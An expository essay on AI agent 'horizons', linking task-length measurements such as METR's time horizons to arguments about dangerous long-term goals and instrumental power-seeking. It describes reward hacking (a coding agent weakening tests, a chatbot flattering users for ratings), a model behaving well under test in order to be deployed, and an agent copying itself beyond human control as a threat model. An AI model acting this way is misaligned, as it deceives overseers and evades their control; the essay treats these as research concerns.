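# Task horizon length as the link between capability gains and dangerous agency in AI systems

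## What "horizon" means and what is being claimed

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking an action, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web, then reading the result and choosing its next action. In AI safety research, "horizon" means how far such a system's work, training or goals extend in time. A common view holds that developers can make agents much more capable only by lengthening their horizons. Another holds that longer horizons make agents dangerous. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the usual reason, which is that a system with long-term objectives has more time to gain and use power, and power helps with almost any objective. Researchers call this an instrumental incentive, a reason to gain resources, influence or continued operation because they are useful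 for something else. If both views are right, agents become more dangerous as they become more capable. If only the second is right, developers could keep agents safe by keeping their horizons short, while losing little capability.

### Agents, rewards and episodes

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) formalises an agent's run as a loop. At each turn, the agent has a history made up of the task, its own past actions and everything the environment has returned. The agent chooses its next action using a policy, a rule that turns this history into probabilities over possible actions. The environment returns an observation, which is added to the history, and the loop repeats until the agent stops or runs out of turns. A verifier then scores the whole run.

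In reinforcement learning, developers improve the policy by letting the agent attempt a task, giving the attempt a number called the reward, and adjusting the model so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. An episode is one attempt, from the start to the final reward, after which the developers reset the situation. For a coding agent, an episode might be an attempt to fix one bug in a fresh copy of a program. *AgentJet* (2026), which describes a training system, notes that an agent may call many tools and change things outside itself before any reward arrives. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the reward is attached to the last token (a word or piece of a word) and every earlier token gets zero, so the training method must determine how much credit the earlier actions deserve.

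The standard objective is a discounted sum. An action counts as good to the extent that it raises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on to the end of the episode. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37 percent of its face value; at 0.9 it counts for practically nothing. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, note that setting γ to zero leaves only the immediate reward, which is the extreme case of myopic training, training that reinforces no action for effects beyond a short span.

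Developers also choose what to reward. Outcome-based training rewards the final result, whatever steps led to it. Process-based training rewards each step by how good it looks to a judge, without waiting for the result. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the machine-learning research organisation Ought, illustrates the difference with an AI business adviser. The outcome-based version learns from the returns its decisions actually produced, so it comes to favour whatever looks good in hindsight. The process-based version learns to imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who may use AI tools to examine them first. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses "process-based" more loosely, for methods that score the intermediate steps and the final answer together. Such methods still reinforce steps because of the results they led to.

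### Why the same training is thought to bring ability and risk

Outcome-based training reinforces whatever works, even if nobody knew the method in advance or recognises it as good when the system finds it. The usual example is Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human judge approving moves one at a time would probably have rated it poorly.

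Reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a route the designers did not want, comes from the same indifference to the route. If a coding agent's reward depends on a set of tests passing, it can repair the program or weaken the tests and get the same reward. This hardly matters in Go, because the rules define a win completely. Most work has no such definition of success, so developers fall back on a proxy, such as passing tests, a high rating from a user, or revenue. A baffling strategy that scores well on a proxy may be a discovery, or the proxy may be scoring it wrongly. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people cannot in general be relied on to tell which. Ought argues further that if corrupting a sensor or an institution is ever an easier way to get a high score than doing the work, sufficiently capable systems will eventually do that.

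Process-based training sacrifices some capability to reduce some of the risk. A judge who rewards only steps that make sense in advance will not reinforce a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, or a swindle whose first steps look pointless. The system can still hack the process by learning to impress the judge. Ought, which favours the process-based approach, concedes that training the whole system on the final result could almost always do better on any single measure.

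Reward hacking can happen in a single step, as when a chatbot flatters its user for a good rating. Horizon length matters because a reward at the end of a long episode can reinforce early actions for their late effects. An agent can then learn to spend the morning tidying a program so that the afternoon's work goes quickly, and the same process can teach it to prepare a deception in one step that benefits it forty steps later.

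### Five quantities called horizon

A model's **task horizon** is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, calls this the time horizon on its reference page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR warns that it measures a task's difficulty, not the time an agent spends working; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. Debugging a complicated system is harder to divide, because each fix exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. METR (2026) therefore describes the horizon as serial human labour replaced, and adds that its value can differ by orders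 of magnitude between kinds of work. The leading models have become hard to place on this scale. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

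**Run length** is how many steps, or how much clock time, an agent works without human intervention. It depends on the customer as much as on the model. If a company requires approval for every command, the run length is one step no matter how capable the agent is.

The **training horizon** is the span of actions over which training assigns credit for a reward. It often equals the episode, but in a later report, *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith cautions against assuming so. Developers call some natural unit an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, but the span over which training penalises a model for ignoring consequences may be different. For example, language models learn to predict text one token at a time, but errors on later tokens also shape the computation the model performs on earlier ones. Training can therefore push the model to look beyond the next token, even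 if each prediction is called an episode.

The **planning horizon** is how many steps ahead a system looks when it chooses an action. Planning here means using a model of the world to choose actions by their predicted consequences, as a chess program does when it gives up its queen to win ten moves later. Coherent behaviour over a long period is only weak evidence of planning. AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out flexible strategies across long games, but Carlsmith leaves open whether it does anything close to representing the long-term consequences of its moves. Trained responses to each situation might be enough to produce the same behaviour.

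A system's **goal horizon** is how far into the future its own goals extend. A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes later than anything the training reward depends on. Carlsmith's example is a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might acquire exactly that goal, or it might acquire the goal of maximising gold coins over all time. A model with the second goal could score just as well in every ten-minute episode, so training would not directly distinguish the two.

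Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its billing system to a new database, a job that would take a skilled engineer eight hours. (The figures in this example are invented but ordinary.) The agent has a task horizon of eight hours on this kind of work, so it has about a 50% chance of succeeding. It finishes in ninety minutes, and because it must ask permission before touching live data, it never works alone for more than twenty minutes. Its developers trained it on small repairs, giving one reward after about fifty actions, or five minutes. When it picks a command, it looks three or four commands ahead, well under a minute. Its goal may end when the tests pass this afternoon, or training may have left it with the goal of keeping billing records free of errors for the next ten years. If it has the ten-year goal, its longest horizon is more than five million times its shortest.

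They also change independently. The company could lengthen the agent's runs by dropping the permission rule, without changing the training horizon. Similar gaps appear in real use. The newsletter Latent Space cites Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, whose median turn lasts around 45 seconds, and compares them with a task horizon of about five hours, which is about 400 times as long. Run length also varies widely within one product. The news site The Decoder reports that by January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

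### The capability claim and the danger claim

The *capability claim* is that the capability benefits of outcome-based training require long horizons. One reason to believe it is that much valuable work produces its benefits late, so training based only on near-term effects seems bound to miss them. A reason to doubt it is that long work may be divisible into short pieces that someone can judge one by one, as Ought hopes to do.

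The *danger claim* is that the danger of AI agents grows mainly with horizon length. Carlsmith argues that a long-term objective gives a system more time to act and also makes temporary sacrifices worthwhile, such as behaving well under test in order to be deployed. A system whose objectives expire soon has less time and less reason to make such sacrifices. But he adds that a very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time. Because of the word "mainly", someone can accept that long horizons add danger and still reject the danger claim because they think a system's skills or its access to critical machinery add more.

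Neither claim implies the other, which leaves four possibilities.

| | Danger claim true | Danger claim false |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability claim true** | Short-horizon systems are fairly safe but weak. Each gain in ability from longer horizons costs some safety. | Short-horizon systems are weak, and short horizons do little to make them safe. |
| **Capability claim false** | Short-horizon systems can be both useful and fairly safe. | Short-horizon systems can be useful, but their safety has to come from something other than short horizons. |

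The two claims affect whether it makes sense to impose a horizon cap, a limit that developers or regulators set on a system's training horizon, planning horizon or run length. If both claims are true, a cap makes systems safer but much less capable, and Carlsmith expects pressure against it because people will want to automate long-term tasks such as running factories and companies. If only the capability claim is true, a cap is a bad tradeoff because it reduces capability and adds little safety. If both are false, a cap sacrifices little capability but also does little for safety, and it is harmful if it reassures people.

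The hopeful case is that the capability claim is false and the danger claim is true. Barak and Edelman defend something close to this in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They expect most of AI's power to come from systems with short-term goals, which by design could not aim at taking over the world, though they could still carry many other risks. Their "short-term" includes the work of software developers, architects and engineers, because a program or a bridge design can be judged on its own merits once it exists, whereas nobody can assess a head of state's strategy with confidence until it has played out. A bridge design may take months, so the systems they have in mind could have a very long task horizon and a short goal horizon. Rising task horizons are therefore no objection to their view.

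### Which horizon each claim is about

A simple version of the pessimistic argument is that long horizons make agents capable and long horizons make agents dangerous, so what makes agents capable also makes them dangerous. This argument is valid only if "horizon" means the same thing in both premises, and on the most natural reading it does not.

The capability claim is about the training horizon, specifically whether training must assign credit across long stretches of action before an agent can do long and difficult work (that is, reach a long task horizon). A variant is about the planning horizon, and concerns whether such work requires looking many steps ahead. The danger claim is mainly about the goal horizon, because the instrumental incentives come from what a system is trying to bring about and when. Run length matters less, but an agent that runs longer without interruption has more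 opportunity to act on whatever goals it has.

With the specific terms restored, the premises are "long training horizons make agents capable" and "long goal horizons make agents dangerous". These premises link capability to danger only if long training horizons also produce long goal horizons, which is plausible. Carlsmith thinks that reinforcement learning on tasks with many sequential steps is likely to produce long-term objectives by default. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith concludes that training models to pursue long-term goals makes beyond-episode goals more likely, then asks whether developers need to train for such goals at all. But the link between training horizons and goal horizons is an empirical claim, and it could be false. For example, an agent trained on thousand-step episodes might not care about anything after the thousandth step.

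The optimistic argument has the same gap in reverse. Capping the training horizon removes the danger that the danger claim describes only if it also shortens the goal horizon, and the gold-coin model shows how it might not. Some developers may even want the agent to have long-term goals. They could reward it every few minutes for actions that a supervisor thinks will raise the company's profits over the next decade. The training horizon would then be a few minutes, but the goal horizon would be ten years if the training worked as intended.

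## How task length is measured and how fast it has grown

The task horizon has a longer record of measurement than the other horizons because outsiders can give a model a job and check whether it finishes. They can seldom see how a company trained the model, and nobody can look up its goals. METR's series runs from GPT-2 (2019) to the models of late 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the resulting chart with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development.

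### Timing people and running models

METR published its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025). The method starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics chips so that a program for testing trading strategies runs thirty times faster. Software scores every task.

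Professionals with about five years' experience on average then did most of the tasks while being timed, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's staff timed the tasks that take only seconds. The data cover more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. This average is taken on a logarithmic scale so that one very slow attempt counts for less. Researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

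Next, each AI model attempted each task about eight times, with the same tools as the people. Every attempt counted as a pass or a fail, and half-finished work usually failed. METR also checks for reward hacking. Software flags suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them.

The last step fits a curve. For each model, METR assumes that the probability p of success on a task that takes people a time t is

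p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

and finds the values of h and β that best match the model's record of passes and fails. This is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% task horizon. The other number, β, is the steepness, or how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. Together they give the horizon at any other success rate. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) writes it as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% success becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β).

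*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, recorded METR's two time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. They were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 80% and even at 50%, a difference of 1.39 in natural log-odds. Going from 25 minutes to 137 minutes takes about 2.45 doublings, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by about 0.57, which divides the odds of success by roughly 1.76.

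An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than 137 minutes, which puts the log-odds of success at about −1.02 and the predicted success rate at a little over 26%. GPT-5 could therefore finish some day-long tasks, but by the same curve it would fail more than one in five half-hour tasks. For 99% reliability, tasks would have to be shorter than about thirty seconds. That last figure is a long extrapolation, and METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

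A model with a 50% success rate also tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. A model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

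### The growth since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025 (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only about 15 minutes, but 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Part of the apparent speed-up came from remeasuring unchanged models. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

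A month later METR estimated the task horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March Cotra, who now works at METR, thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment and colleagues that added tasks far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The 50% horizon of these models may be shorter than a working week, because models sometimes finish tasks well beyond their horizon. On the curve for GPT-5,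 a task twice as long as the horizon still has about a 36% chance of success.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

These rows use different tasks and different sets of models, so they do not show a steady acceleration. Recent growth is clearly faster than the average since 2019. But Kwa and colleagues had already found a doubling time of about three months for 2024 models alone, though they thought there was too little data to extrapolate. The latest update's doubling time of 3.6 months is close to that earlier figure.

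### The trend is firmer than the hours

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty about human task times affects the horizons and their trend. METR's fit treats each task's human time as exactly known, although that time may rest on a couple of attempts or on an estimate. Accounting for this uncertainty changed doubling times by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much more sensitive, and a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

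Overestimating every human completion time by the same factor would not change the growth trend, because the trend depends on ratios. If every human time were doubled, every model's horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would distort the trend more. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR may have introduced such an error by assigning stronger people to harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check.

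Uncertainty is greatest at the top of the scale, where tasks are scarce. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January 2026 suite and relied on estimates for the others. In a March 2026 note, METR found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction would cut those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any cut from 0% to 60%.

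A few tasks can change the estimated horizon substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to a little over seven, mostly because this removed its high scores on a handful of machine-learning research problems. METR thinks those scores were genuine. The estimate can also fall when performance improves. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve shallower and extended its upper end, and without them the curve dropped more steeply. Cotra's count of actual successes is easier to interpret. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably.

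Equal steps on the chart do not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on unseen groups of tasks. The curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are only slightly harder for AI systems than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nobody knows whether the nearly straight relation elsewhere on the scale will continue for tasks longer than those METR has.

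Measured task length also depends on who does the task. METR's contractors start with little context, as a new hire would. When Kwa and colleagues compared them with the people who maintained METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. A two-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take someone who knows the program well only ten or twenty minutes. Any safety limit written in hours of human work would have to specify how familiar the person is with that work.

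### Work that calls for judgment

METR's suite favours tasks that software can score, which are also the easiest to use for outcome-based training. Most office work has vaguer instructions and no automatic test. To gauge the difference, Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks against a list of 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each extra point was associated with a success rate roughly 8 percentage points lower than a task's length would predict. Their tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

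Models succeeded less often on messier tasks, but their performance on them was rising just as fast. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points over the period studied in both the messier and the tidier half. This is decent evidence that progress is not confined to the tidiest problems, though the suite had no very messy tasks.

The November 2026 update also included tasks whose answers people had to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation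 design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

Tests in actual workplaces also give lower results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which Naam based on the models' scores on a general capability index. Still, according to Newsroom America, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign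 than on METR's original suite. Finishing a week-long software task with a checkable answer therefore doesn't show that a model can replace an employee for a week.

Another difficulty is that very long tasks may not really be single tasks. Debugging is hard to split up, but Cotra points out that a month-long software project can be divided into parts, and that people nearly always have to divide a project that takes several years. If most large projects are bundles of shorter ones, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a project of any size moving, given enough copies and good records. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. But it could work for many projects, and then the difference between an 80-hour horizon and an 800-hour one would matter much less than the difference between one hour and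 ten.

### What the measure can contribute to the danger claim

The danger claim concerns what an agent wants and over what period, and METR's task-length figure measures neither. Each run starts from written instructions in a prepared environment and ends when the agent submits its work. Pass rates alone do not show whether a model cares only about the current task or has plans for next year. The checks for reward hacking are meant to correct the score, though they can also catch misconduct during a run.

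A long task horizon also does not imply a long planning horizon. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by an early version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. Poor planning or choice of tools accounted for four of GPT-4's failures and six of o1's. Since o1 was failing on harder tasks, its planning may still have improved. But the counts suggest that some of the progress came from better recovery from errors. A model that reads an error message and tries something else will complete longer tasks even if it looks no further ahead.

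As METR warns, the score doesn't measure how long the agent takes to do a task. It also doesn't measure the agent's training horizon. Two companies could reach the same score even if one trained its agent by rewarding whole projects and the other by rewarding short pieces of them. The growth in task horizons is therefore consistent with the capability claim being either true or false.

METR's figures can help estimate which harmful projects are within an agent's reach. Kwa and colleagues mention developing weapons and an AI system copying itself beyond human control, both of which involve long chains of difficult work. An agent that fails most day-long software tasks is unlikely to manage either alone. But the 50% horizon may be the wrong one to use. Even a small chance of success is worrying if an agent can fail without consequences and try again. When a single mistake would expose the agent,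 the relevant horizon is the much shorter one at which it almost never fails. A real attempt would also probably be messier than anything in METR's suite, with people working against it.

The figures cannot show that length itself makes agents dangerous, because the task horizon is hard to separate from general skill. METR's March 2026 note found that the curves predicted unseen results best when all models shared the same steepness. Under that assumption, a model with a longer horizon is more likely to succeed at tasks of every length, including ten-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian likewise found that METR's horizons almost coincide with a rescaled ability score, which is not expressed in hours and reflects a model's results on every task in the suite. If harmful incidents became more common as task horizons rose, this would fit equally well with the claim that length makes agents dangerous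 and with the view that more skilled systems do more damage over any period. Telling the two apart would require comparing agents of similar skill whose goals or runs differ in length.

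## How skill on short tasks becomes ability on long ones

Long tasks consist of short steps, so an agent can improve at long tasks just by failing less often at each step. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that one step's result has no effect on the next, and that any mistake ruins the task. The agent then gets through t steps with probability p^t, and the number of steps it completes with probability s is

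H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, ln(0.5)/ln(0.99) gives about 69 steps at even odds. At 99.9% it gives about 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, though it looks like a trivial gain on a nearly solved benchmark. Halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that task length can therefore keep doubling while scores on short tasks seem to level off. Doubling the length from 69 steps to 138 takes half a percentage point of extra accuracy, and the next doubling takes a quarter of a point. In principle, all the growth that METR measured could have come this way, from training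 on short tasks alone, in which case the capability claim would be false.

But the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never fixes its mistakes. If an agent gets one step in a hundred wrong but notices and fixes nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. However, *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside information. In one comparison it describes, a model with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a model with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because a strong model's remaining mistakes are more fundamental. An agent working on a computer is better placed to correct itself, because failed tests and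 error messages supply outside information.

### When the steps are easy and the plan is given

A model may fail a long task because it cannot do one of the steps, because it chose the wrong steps, or because it slipped while carrying them out. Sinha and colleagues isolated the third kind of failure by giving each model all the knowledge and the plan it needed. For the knowledge, they provided a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. As the plan, they named a word at each turn, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

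They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge.

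Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. This might have been because the text was getting longer, or because the models were reacting to their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues changed a chosen fraction of a model's past answers to wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone has some effect. The more errors they planted, the further accuracy fell. Length barely affected models with more than 200 billion parameters, but they still made more mistakes when their history contained mistakes. One likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and a page of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

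Reasoning before answering removed this effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking first were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Or they may have started afresh each turn, because the software deletes earlier reasoning from the history. Models that didn't reason first also did better when the experimenters removed their history, which supports the second explanation. Telling a model to check its work did not fully solve the problem.

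Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one reply. When Sinha and colleagues asked for an immediate answer, even DeepSeek-V3, a model with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. At 80% success, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula, their per-step accuracies were about 99.95% and 99.99%, a difference of only 0.04 percentage points. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Adding up a list is also much simpler than real work, and Sinha and colleagues treat success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks.

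The gain from reasoning makes it harder to say what counts as "short" training. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers to single problems, and a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives the reward. The training horizon is therefore long in tokens, though the work is only one self-contained problem. The amount of work matters more in the debate about horizons, because the question is whether developers must train on whole projects.

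### The half-life model and its failure

The formula uses the number of steps in a task, but METR measures task length in minutes of human work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) adapted the idea to minutes by assuming that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however much it has already done. If this chance, called the hazard rate, is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, as the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample falls with time. METR's 50% task horizon is then the agent's half-life. Under this assumption, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

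If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. GPT-5, released later, fits worse. Its 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes.

The constant-hazard model fits people even less well. The humans METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six-hour tasks.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, though combining results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

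In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. New fits to METR's data had used a Weibull curve, in which the probability of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the overall scale and k determines whether the hazard rises or falls as the task goes on. A k of 1 means a constant hazard, and anything lower means a falling one. The fitted k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.1%, the agents' curve predicts about 6%, and the human curve about 20%. As models improved over the years, k hardly changed. Nearly all the progress came from changes in λ that lowered the hazard at every point in a task. This is roughly what we would expect if models were getting better at steps in general rather than at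 long tasks in particular.

However, the apparent fall in the hazard may come from mixing tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a suite are treacherous and half are easy, each kind with its own constant hazard. Agents fail nearly all the longer treacherous tasks, so their successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy kind, and the pooled curve flattens as it would if the hazard fell within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR-style curves alone cannot rule it out. A curve whose steepness β is below 1 can result from hazards that are constant, falling or rising within tasks, and GPT-5's published horizons imply a β of about 0.8. Zhao also cites an analysis of METR's data that used repeated runs to correct for differences in difficulty and found that hazards rise within tasks.

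Zhao also tested whether lengthening a task makes its opening steps harder. In four preregistered experiments, two open reasoning models each worked on the same problem at two lengths. In every experiment, doubling the number of steps lowered the models' average accuracy on the steps both versions shared. The longer version also had longer lookup lists, which accounted for the largest part of the drop. So the p measured on a short task may be too high for the same step in a long one, in which case the compounding formula overestimates success on long tasks.

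### Where agents break as tasks lengthen

Real tasks cause kinds of failure that running sums do not. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened more than 700 tasks in four settings (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots) by controlled amounts. They extended some by adding a necessary step, such as a permission check, and others by joining separate tasks into one. Their data consist of more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

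Agents' success rates held steady or declined gradually over the first task extensions, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few extensions for web agents and later for agents working on operating systems and databases, while robots got worse almost at once. A constant error rate per step would produce a smoother decline, though some of the abruptness may come from the extensions adding unequal numbers of steps. Because these patterns differ between settings, no single number of steps marks the point where agents fail.

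An AI judge then sorted the failures into seven types. Bad planning, lost information and forgotten instructions accounted for a substantial share. One shopping agent filtered for new products, but after browsing for a long time, it put a refurbished one in the basket, even though the instruction was still in the text it was reading. A database agent failed to remove deleted records from an early table, so every later analysis that used the table had the same error. The sorting is approximate. On 40 failures, two human experts agreed only moderately well (0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the judge matched one of them more closely (0.84).

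Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to cure these failures. Their main comparison used GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. METR's later measurements show that agents have since moved well past such limits, but they don't identify the cause. Possible causes include training and the harness, which is the software around the model that runs its tools, stores its notes and retries failed actions. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. Some harnesses extend an agent's task horizon without changing its training horizon. They split a project into sub-tasks and show the model only the history of the current one, which keeps a mistake in one sub-task from affecting the others.

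Harnesses that trim the history may still need a model trained for the purpose. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) studied models trained on workflows of four, eight and 16 actions, and found that training on a view trimmed to recent events transferred poorly to the full view.

### Why long training episodes are expensive

Agents that lose their way on long tasks can be trained on such tasks, but rewards become rare if they are given only at the end. A policy that is right 90% of the time at each step earns the reward in 59% of five-step attempts, but in only 0.5% of 50-step attempts. Earning one reward therefore takes about eight actions on the five-step task and about 9,700 on the 50-step task.

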